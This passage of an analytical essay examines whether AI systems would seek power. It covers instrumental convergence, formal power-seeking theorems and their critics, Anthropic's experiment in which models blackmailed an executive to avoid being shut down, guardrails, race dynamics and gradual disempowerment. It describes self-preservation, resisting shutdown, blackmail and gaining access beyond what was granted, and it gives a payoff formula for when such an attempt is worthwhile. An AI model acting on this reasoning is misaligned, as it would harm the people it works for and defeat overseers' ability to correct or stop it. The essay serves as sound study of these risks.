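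Yudkowsky has raised a similar difficulty about the paperclip story, complaining that people misread it as a warning against asking for something silly. He worries more about designers aiming at something valuable and the system ending up with a different goal, as worthless to them as paperclips. A limit in the instructions might then not limit the system at all.

AI Frontiers also qualifies its own argument. Developers now give language models a second phase of training, which rewards long chains of reasoning that reach correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. This is closer to the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people sometimes find incomprehensible, and it may push models back towards strange behaviour. In one respect, though, the training goal is more like making a million paperclips than making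 as many as possible. An answer is either right or wrong, so the score has a maximum, and training raises the probability of reaching it. Whether a model checks its work sensibly or goes to absurd lengths depends partly on whether the developer penalises effort or limits its time.

Somebody has to choose those limits and accept the losses that come with them. Most buyers would lose nothing from a cap of a million paperclips, because they have no use for more. Taylor's example was a system told to win money on the stock market, which might cause a crash without any regard for the damage. Its owner could cap the winnings at a million dollars, but would give up every dollar beyond that.

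## Must power be granted, or would a capable system acquire it? From 2008

An owner who won't cap a trading system's winnings can still limit its access, for instance to a single brokerage account. That protects people only if the system stays within that limit. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a capable system would have reason to exceed it, because money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal. If he was right, the power objection fails, since a system could acquire power that nobody granted.

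### The chess robot

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) set out to show that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. In a talk that March, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If somebody switches it off, it can't play chess, so it has a strong reason to prevent that. If somebody gives it a different goal, it will stop working towards chess, so it also has reason to protect the goal it has. Extra computing time, energy and matter would let it play more or better chess, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it takes them from. Omohundro expected it to behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

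Staying on and gathering resources are instrumental goals, which the robot would pursue because they help it achieve its main goal, even if it doesn't fear death or enjoy wealth. Omohundro called them drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." That definition allows that designers might counteract them, but he doubted that simple barriers would work. He argued that if rewriting its own software would help a system achieve its goal, the system would treat a lock on that software as a problem to solve.

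A real system, full of accidents and compromises, might not be so single-minded. Omohundro answered with an argument from economics. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $100 for each move to a city it prefers. After three moves it is back where it started, with $300 less. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such faults, and would end up acting as though it were maximising a single score. This seems the weakest step in the argument. Bostrom later noted that an agent loses little by keeping inconsistent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who will exploit them. But the chess robot doesn't need perfectly consistent preferences to have a reason to avoid being switched off. It only has to plan ahead for something it can't do while off.

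Omohundro (2016) reported in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this reasoning, but that adults at some of his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a Utrecht University blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, makes a calmer objection. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the moves its designers told it to search, so it makes no sense to expect the program to pursue that goal by stepping outside the game. This is right about ordinary chess programs, which search only chess moves and so will never consider hiding the plug. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith's long report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, similarly excludes the Go program AlphaGo, whose model of the world covers only the board. Carlsmith reserves the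 worry for systems with what he calls strategic awareness, which can work out, about as well as people can, what would happen if they had more computing power or tried to stop someone turning them off, and which use the answers when they plan. Omohundro's robot needs to be a system of that kind. The blog post also raises the case of algorithms with a wider search space, and a language model that reads a company's email and operates its computers has a very wide one.

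### Bostrom's version

In a 2012 paper, Bostrom put the claim more carefully as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some intermediate goals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He disliked the word "drive", noting that people file tax returns to avoid trouble without having any drive to do so.

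Bostrom listed five such goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Each has exceptions. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to protect a particular copy, as long as some copy keeps pursuing the goal. An agent with reliable expert advice may gain nothing by becoming more intelligent. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it finds a good rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

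Bostrom's exceptions for resources matter most here. He argued that a superintelligence without rivals could gather resources so easily that even one that cared only about its home planet would go on collecting them elsewhere, to build better defences and more computers. But an agent might not find this worth the effort if it lacked the technology to do it easily, or if it was competing with others of similar power. An AI system released today would be in roughly that last position, surrounded by people, companies and other AI systems. Bostrom's qualification therefore gives some support to the power objection, at least for systems that are not far more capable than everyone around them.

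That support might not last. A system that calculates the digits of pi could cooperate with people for years because cooperation gets it more digits. Bostrom warned that its behaviour would change as soon as it expected to get more digits without cooperating.

### Two doors

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2021.

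In a simplified example, a robot faces two doors and can never come back through either. The left door leads to one final state, in which the robot is off. The right door lets it choose among three final states: a workshop, a library and a garden. A goal assigns a number to each of the four final states, and the robot goes to the one with the highest number.

If the four numbers are drawn independently at random from the same range, each state has a one in four chance of being the best. The best state therefore lies behind the right door three times in four. A robot with a randomly chosen goal usually avoids the off state, even though nobody gave it a goal about survival.

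Turner and colleagues define an agent's *power* in a given state as how well it could do from there, averaged over possible goals. In symbols,

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward from the best plan starting in state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the agent can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay. If the robot's next step takes it to a state worth *M*, where it then stays, its future reward is γ*M* + γ²*M* + …, which adds up to γ*M*/(1 − γ). The factor in front turns this back into *M*. If each state's worth is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a robot that has gone left gets ½ on average. A robot that has gone right gets the best of three numbers, which averages ¾, so in this sense it has more power.

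The theorem doesn't depend on that way of drawing numbers. Suppose the numbers are any four different ones, say 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four states, and the 10 is behind the left door in 6 of them and behind the right door in 18. Swapping the off state's number with one from the right turns any goal that favours the left door into one that favours the right. That swap alone shows that at least half of the arrangements favour the right door. But there are three states to swap with, so each goal favouring the left has three counterparts favouring the right.

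Turner and colleagues proved the "at least half" version for many environments in which one choice leaves open a copy of every option the other does, plus others. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised the fraction to at least three-quarters in the original paper's small example, where an agent can avoid being shut down. They thought that in the video game *Pac-Man*, perhaps only one goal in a million would make it best to die immediately.

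The agent also has to care about the future. Suppose each door opens onto a corridor with its own random number, and the robot considers only its next step. It then compares only the two corridors' numbers and goes left half the time, however many rooms lie beyond.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers optimal agents, which always find the best plan, in environments with a finite number of states that they can observe completely. Real AI systems make mistakes and observe only part of their environment. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this and expected the main conclusions to carry over, but they did not prove it.

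Power in the theorem also differs from power over people. The robot that goes right has more options without reducing anyone else's. Keeping options open can even prevent damage. By the same theorem, a robot crossing a room tends not to smash a vase immediately, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but said they did not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

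Finally, the theorem counts every arrangement of a goal equally, though designers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues granted that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but replied that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that results like this one fall well short of supporting the fear of catastrophe. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

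- Power would help with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
- Many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. So an agent won't necessarily seek power just because power is useful, let alone go to extremes to get it. The argument for catastrophe depends on an agent going to those extremes, but Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues' results are mostly about avoiding shutdown.

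He draws on two other philosophers to distinguish keeping options open from disempowering people. Dmitri Gallow found that agents might well favour keeping their options open, even if we assume little about their motives, but argued that disempowering humanity could remove options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Adam Bales distinguished three things disempowerment might mean: AI systems might hold illegitimate power over people, people might lose the ability to build flourishing lives, or people might lose their influence over civilisation's key decisions. The theorem establishes none of these, and it is compatible with an agent that shuts itself down because it values shutting down most.

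Thorstad also discusses an older model that deals with resources directly. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) imagined a universe divided into regions, and an agent that adds up how much it values the state of each one. Suppose that nothing in the human region can change the agent's score by more than 5, and that stripping the region would let it gain 6 elsewhere. Then every best plan takes resources from the human region. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, noting that he cares little about coffee beans and grinds them every morning. Designers would presumably make the agent value the human region highly. If the region could affect the score by 50, a gain of 6 elsewhere would no longer justify ruining it. The model therefore makes the argument about missing variables precise, but gives no independent reason to think that the variable will be missing.

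His objection to random goals is simpler. A person who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favour harming her, but this is little guide to what the person will do. Thorstad (2026) develops the point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that counting rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. That seems doubtful for a system that learns values reasonably well from reasonably good training.

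A simple calculation supports him. Suppose training produces a robot that accepts being switched off in 99 cases out of 100, and a robot with a random goal in the remaining one. The chance that the robot avoids the off state is 0.01 × 0.75, or 0.75 per cent. The 75 per cent comes from the theorem, but the size of the risk depends mostly on the 1 per cent, which the theorem does not help to estimate.

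Thorstad also objects that these models make agents "wise fools", clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough to describe with a basic model of learning from rewards. A system with any serious understanding of morality might think about shutdown quite differently. He also shows that the same counting can favour the opposite choice. He replaces the off state with a sealed region called Dreamland, where the system does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three behind the right door, a robot with random rewards goes left into Dreamland nine times in twelve, again three in four. Perhaps most agents really would enter Dreamland, which would give engineers an easy remedy. Or perhaps a sensible agent would see that nine ways of counting sheep are worth much the same. Thorstad has more sympathy with the second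 answer, which would make counting states a poor way to predict behaviour.

### What survives

The Dreamland example weakens the theorem more than it weakens Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. None of Dreamland's nine states contains any chess, so the robot would value them equally and treat them as one. We should therefore count only outcomes that differ in ways relevant to the goal, and for a goal about the outside world, there are far more of these while the system is running. This seems a reasonable defence of Omohundro, but it depends on what goals the system actually has, and Turner and colleagues hoped to do without that information.

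In a partial reply about training, Turner and Tadepalli speculated that different reward settings would give advanced systems different internal goals, and that most settings would therefore produce agents that seek power. Thorstad answers that this claim needs its own detailed argument, since the formal results don't cover it.

There is some evidence that trained systems can learn to seek resources without being directly rewarded for it. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. They rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams nevertheless learned to take control of blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock ramps away before the seekers could use them. However, the game was small, and the researchers hadn't tried to discourage this behaviour.

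Thorstad also replies to the informal case for dangerous goals. Russell imagined a superintelligence that, asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, induces tumours in every living person to run medical trials. Thorstad put the idea to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rejected it and explained that the point of curing cancer was to save lives. He accepts that training will produce some misaligned goals, but notes that misalignment can be as minor as slightly overvaluing green tea. He wants a reason to expect errors large enough to outweigh, for the system, the harm of disempowering humanity. This is a fair demand, but a model's account of what it would do is weak evidence of what it will do when given tools and a task.

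The power objection is also broader than the claim Thorstad attacks, because it concerns any serious harm. A system that took over a hospital's computers could cause serious harm without permanently disempowering humanity. So even if Thorstad is right about catastrophe, a system might still acquire power that nobody gave it.

### Power held and power sought

Carlsmith uses an example to show why it matters whether a system seeks power. He imagines an AI system that manages an electrical grid and is meant to supply towns A and B. A fault in its objective makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system isn't trying to get more computing power or to stop engineers from removing it. The harm from such systems, Carlsmith writes, "is more easily limited by the power they already have". They also don't resist correction, so it is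 hard to see how the fault could go uncorrected until it threatened everyone.

A system that seeks power lacks that limit. Carlsmith compares ordinary technological accidents to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable system that sought power would work against the people trying to contain it. The parcel depot's planner is safer in this respect because it can only fill in a roster.

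Carlsmith recognised that a system might have a bad goal and still not seek power. Training could teach it never to consider plans for gaining power, much as most people never consider murder. He thought it would be very good news if this were easy, but he suspected it would be delicate, because the system would have to keep overlooking something useful that it was able to notice.

He answers the objection that most people aren't power-hungry by saying that their circumstances explain part of this. Few people try to build a billion-dollar company, because it takes enormous effort and has a small chance of success, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent. These are subjective estimates for a chain of six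 claims, of which power-seeking is only one.

### How much access is enough?

The cheque suggests a way to see where the power objection returns. Let *p* be a system's chance of success if it tries to gain more access. Let *G* be how much the extra access would help its goal, and *L* how much it would lose if people caught it and shut it down or restricted it. Let *K* be the weight its own goals give to not doing such a thing at all. An attempt is worthwhile to the system only if

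*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L* + *K*

Omohundro's chess robot has a *K* of zero. If *G* is 10 and *L* is 40, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent. A system that can only answer questions in a chat window might have a 5 per cent chance, so it does better by behaving well. If it administers the company's computers, its chance might be 90 per cent, which makes the attempt worthwhile. Someone has to grant the initial access in both cases, but that access needn't include control of anything dangerous, as long as it makes the next step likely enough to succeed.

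A bounded goal can also offer protection by reducing *G*, and good monitoring does so by lowering *p*. In these terms, Thorstad argues that *K* will be large. If *K* is 20, no chance of success is high enough to make an attempt worthwhile, because the system can't gain more than 10. But *L* can all but disappear once operators have decided to replace the system. It then has little left to lose, so if *K* is small, even a poor chance of success may be worth taking.

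Intelligence alone doesn't determine *p*. Carlsmith stresses that success depends on the opposition as well as the system's abilities, and future defenders will probably have AI systems of their own. A laboratory that notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down. It would be much harder to get rid of a system that had already copied itself to an unknown number of computers. The power objection is therefore most persuasive about the early steps, when the system has little access and people can still undo what it does.

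### A simulated workplace

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment that placed 16 language models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model had a business goal and handled a company's email. It could read messages and send its own without human approval. The messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it, and that the executive was having an affair.

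Many of the models tried to blackmail the executive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but did it anyway, which makes GPT-4o's sensible answer about cancer less reassuring. In other versions of the experiment, either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans could by itself produce harmful behaviour. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

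The obvious criticism is that the scenario was contrived, and Anthropic's researchers said much the same. They had deliberately closed off most harmless ways for the model to pursue its goal. They had also placed the affair and the threat close together in a few messages, which may have suggested that the model was supposed to use the affair to counter the threat. They knew of no such behaviour in real use. Language models are trained on many stories about threatened machines, so the model may have been continuing one instead of reasoning that it needed to survive.

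One result counts against the idea that the models were only acting out a story. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. What a model writes about its situation may not drive its behaviour, but a model that was acting out a story would have had little reason to behave better when it thought the situation was fictional.

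The rates come from mid-2025 models under conditions designed to provoke this behavior, so they don't indicate how often an AI system in an ordinary office would do it. The experiment is more useful for showing how access can give a model power. Nobody gave the model authority over the executive, but it had a mailbox containing information it could use as leverage. If a person had approved each outgoing message, the threat would probably never have reached the executive. Requiring approval is the remedy implied by the power objection, but a company would have to regard an email account as power worth guarding.

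## Why not keep it as an adviser? Competition and delegation since 2012

A company could require a person's approval for everything its AI system does, not only for its emails. The system would then just give advice, and people would act on it. If an adviser were nearly as useful as a system that acts, nobody would have much reason to grant wide control, and the power objection would be hard to answer.

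### Tools and services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, for neglecting the possibility of keeping AI as an adviser. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but isn't designed to maximise anything in the world. It scores routes by factors such as distance and traffic, then shows the driver the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings to see another.

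*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions of the two kinds of system. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and the main alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the step that follows it in nearly all modern software, and that a very capable tool would be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent.

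An AI adviser's safety depends on how its plans are summarized. If asked how to prevent human suffering, it might offer one plan that kills everybody and another that cures all diseases. Anyone would reject the first. But the second might be long and complicated and include something nearly as bad, and the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the summary might not mention it. This could happen even if the adviser weren't deceitful, because whoever designed the summary had to decide which effects to show, and could have overlooked the same things as whoever wrote the objective.

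In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that researchers pictured advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its goals because they had borrowed an idealised model of human decision-makers. He preferred to think of it as "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that do particular jobs and together cover everything a general intelligence could do. He told the Effective Altruism Global conference in 2018 that agents still exist in this picture, but as products rather than its centre. In a definition quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI services*, he denied that agents were "a natural or necessary engine of progress in themselves."

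At a parcel depot, one service might forecast demand, another might plan routes, and a third might estimate how tired the drivers are. More vans or money wouldn't help any of them do its task. But the owner could buy an agent that uses all three and runs the depot. Drexler's argument suggests that people could get most of what they want from AI without handing everything to one agent, but they might not choose to do so.

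### What approval costs

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks people mostly wouldn't keep a capable AI system as just an adviser. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that people want results, and that advice is only a substitute. For example, someone who asks for directions would rather get to the destination without driving.

Requiring a person to approve a program's advice also slows the process by a larger factor as the program gets faster. Suppose a program takes a minute to work out a change to a delivery route, and a dispatcher takes another minute to approve it. Removing the dispatcher would make the process twice as fast. If the program becomes ten times faster but the dispatcher still takes a minute, each change takes 1.1 minutes, and removing the dispatcher would make the process eleven times as fast.

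Having people check a program's choices can also stop helping. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders, but later players mostly picked from moves their programs suggested. By about 2007, he reports, human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided who won. In high-frequency trading, no firm could stay profitable with many people in the loop, so when something goes wrong, people struggle to find the fault before the losses mount. He thinks this makes the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital unsurprising.

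Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to examine, or run an experiment when it is unsure, learns more from the same amount of computing. He adds a short proof that an agent with enough experience should do at least as well as a tool at any task, since it can always limit itself to giving advice. That seems right about performance, but it leaves out whatever the agent damages while gaining the experience, which for a chess program is only a lost game. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

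### A predictor that checks the agent

By 2025 the leading AI companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents. That year a group led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, proposed an alternative called Scientist AI (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025). A Scientist AI would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities, without pursuing any goal in the world. Scientists could use it to generate hypotheses and design experiments, and AI researchers could use it to help build more capable AI safely. It could also act as a guardrail by checking the actions an ordinary agent proposes.

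The guardrail partly answers Branwen. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent proposing to install a software patch. Suppose the predictor estimates the chance of a serious outage at 1 in 1,000 if nobody installs the patch and 1 in 100 if the agent does. The patch multiplies the odds of an outage by about ten, so a guardrail that allows them to no more than double would block it. Because a machine makes this comparison, it might take far less time than a dispatcher would. A company in a hurry could still raise the threshold or do without the guardrail.

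All this requires a predictor that has no goals of its own. Language models learn by imitating human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then train them to win people's approval, which rewards an answer for its effect on the listener. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe two changes meant to avoid this. First, the training data would record most ordinary sources as claims that somebody made. The predictor would learn that a mine's owner called the mine safe on a certain date, and would have to work out whether it was. Second, developers would never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. A forecast that a candidate will lose an election may keep the candidate's supporters at home and so help cause the loss. A predictor rewarded whenever its forecasts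 came true could learn to make such forecasts, but one trained only to explain a fixed set of data has no incentive to do so.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind its guardrail. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors do that, and nothing in the training directly favours them. If a disaster needed ten independent errors, each with a one in ten chance, it would happen one time in ten billion. Errors with a common cause would be much more likely to occur together, so the proof needs an assumption about training. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, or people who misuse an honest predictor. The researchers specify what the system for labelling claims must do but haven't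 supplied a finished method, and they note that someone could still build the predictor into an agent.

Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, disagrees with him about the level of danger. LeCun thinks today's AI systems pose no catastrophic risk to humanity, according to the same article. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Panda, 2026) reports that in February LeCun called the obsession with artificial general intelligence overhyped.

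The two also differ about the remedy. Bengio would take goals out of the most capable part of the system. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun expects future systems to have objectives, with guardrails built in. LeCun's design is like giving the delivery planner a hard limit of eight hours a shift. It works only for dangers that somebody has thought to rule out. Bengio's guardrail has some of the same weakness, because it estimates the chance of specific harms, which somebody has to name. Its advantage is that a person can ask a good predictor about "serious injury to drivers" without foreseeing that long shifts will cause it.

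### A race between two teams

These designs protect no one if a rival gets ahead by leaving them out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

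A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The stronger team has a capability of 0.8 and the weaker one 0.5.

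If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose a safety of 0.5. The more capable team wins, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, so a win is worth 0.5 on average. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by about one percentage point, a gain of about 0.005. But the cut would also add 0.01 to the chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team benefits from changing its safety level.

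If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker one realises that it will probably lose, so it has less to protect and takes bigger risks. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety equal to half its capability. The stronger team wins with a safety of 0.4, so the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent.

If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker one would give up nearly all its precautions if that let it win, since it has nothing to lose. It could then score almost 0.5. To stay ahead, the stronger team can keep a safety level of at most 0.3, its lead in capability, which makes the chance of disaster 70 per cent.

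| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster in this race | Average over all possible pairs of teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 0.4 | 60% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 0.3 | 70% | 67% |

So information makes the race more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The race was always safest when teams knew nobody's capability, including their own. Whether it's worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between them. If enmity falls to 0.5, the stronger team chooses a safety of about 0.53 when it knows only its own capability and 0.6 when it knows both teams'. More competitors usually make disaster more likely. With no information and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent.

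AI companies should not necessarily keep more secrets as a result. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements, both of which would reduce the danger more directly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race encourages secrecy anyway, which hinders public debate about the risks.

The model's worst results also depend on strong hostility between teams. If a rival's success were only a tenth as bad for a team as a disaster, a lead of 0.1 would be enough for the stronger team to take every precaution. Most companies presumably don't think a competitor's success is as bad as a global catastrophe, though governments might come closer to seeing a rival's victory that way. People who don't believe there is a risk of disaster will cut precautions whether or not they are hostile to their rivals.

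*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, describes it as a static game, in which the teams don't respond to one another over time. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han put pairs of people into a race where they could respond to each other. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but increased their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

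The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the groups at 60 and 90 per cent. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. But people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead. The researchers hadn't planned these last analyses, so the results are only suggestive. The setback also fell entirely on the person who took the risk, so an AI developer whose mistakes hurt other people has one less reason to hold back than the participants did.

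### Why people would deploy a flawed system

Carlsmith's 2021 report considers the same problem from the viewpoint of someone deciding whether to release a particular system, and begins with a point supporting the power objection. If engineers can't stop cleaning robots from killing cats, people won't buy them, so we should expect many robot companies to fail but few cats to be killed.

Carlsmith is more worried about systems that are useful and seem to behave well. A developer might release one by mistake because the tests didn't include the circumstances in which it goes wrong, or because the system understood what the testers wanted to see. The world also changes after release, and a system may gain knowledge and abilities it didn't have during testing.

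Others might release a system while knowing or strongly suspecting that it has a fault. The system could make money for years before the fault matters. They might expect to contain any trouble, want to help cure a disease, or fear that a less careful competitor will release a system first. Much of the harm may also fall on other people. Suppose a company expects to earn $100 million from a system that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so releasing the system is a bad bargain for society. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying the first $1 billion, its own expected loss is only $10 million, so it can still expect to gain $90 million.

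Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, but notes that emitters rarely suffer much from their own emissions, whereas a sufficiently bad AI failure would hurt the people who caused it along with everyone else. Even an ordinary failure can be very expensive for the company responsible. He cites estimates that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

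The risk also depends on the number of developers. If 20 of them face the decision independently, and each has a 5 per cent chance of releasing something dangerous, the chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent. Their decisions wouldn't really be independent, because a good safety method or a bad assumption could spread to all of them. Still, the outcome depends partly on the least careful developer, and a developer that spends less on safety may also move faster.

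To show how strong the temptation could be, Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees more intelligent than people. The chimpanzees live in a laboratory and will design vaccines or business strategies in return for food and entertainment. They don't care about helping anyone, and would take power if it got them more food. Carlsmith thinks that during a pandemic, people would feel strong pressure to have them design a vaccine. Soon other people would want their help to win elections or wars, and anyone who refused would fall behind. Each new use would give the chimpanzees a little more influence outside the laboratory.

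### Losing control without a takeover

Carlsmith wouldn't be surprised if some of those uses gave the chimpanzees a reason to seek power for themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system ever sought power.

Their argument starts with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. Just as importantly, economies and governments can't work without them. Around 60 per cent of the United States' GDP has long gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who will follow orders. If AI systems do most of this work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, who then have less influence as customers. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its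 citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which often depend less on their citizens and answer to them less.

This outcome can come about without anyone wanting it. A firm that insists on close human supervision loses business to one that doesn't, so it relaxes the supervision. A government automates its administration because a rival state has done so. The owner of a parcel depot might let a program assign the shifts, then hire the drivers, then negotiate with suppliers, and have a good reason each time. The programs may all do exactly what their owners asked, but people still lose overall influence, because keeping it was never part of any program's objective.

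This is a serious challenge to the power objection, which depends on sensible people refusing to hand over control. Here they hand it over in pieces, and refusing to hand over any single piece might well be foolish.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice and object, the usual remedies could weaken each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use some of the money to influence politicians and public opinion. A government could tax those companies and share out the proceeds, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state depended less and less on them. People might remain prosperous with little say over anything, or in the worst case be unable to afford land, energy and food. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

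Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that every feedback in this story makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, so real history would include conflict and reversals. Inventors may make a technology possible, but other people decide whether to use it. This seems a fair criticism of any claim that the process is inevitable. It is less reassuring about the result, since Jedlička also expects that the conflict itself could be among the worst consequences of advanced AI. Opposition may also come too late, because strikes work best while employers still need workers, and many people may not see a reason to strike until later.

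### Self-driving cars and social media

Carlsmith conceded that drug companies also gain a lot by being first but haven't raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulators, courts and customers prevent it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar case more fully in a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that treats AI as a "normal technology".

They point out that industries have often raced to the bottom on safety. American steamboat operators, meatpackers, mine owners and clothing manufacturers all neglected it, because customers and workers couldn't easily judge the danger and companies could leave others to bear the harm. Regulation ended these races by making companies face the consequences through inspections, standards and liability. On this account, competition is dangerous mainly when companies don't bear the consequences of their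 own carelessness.

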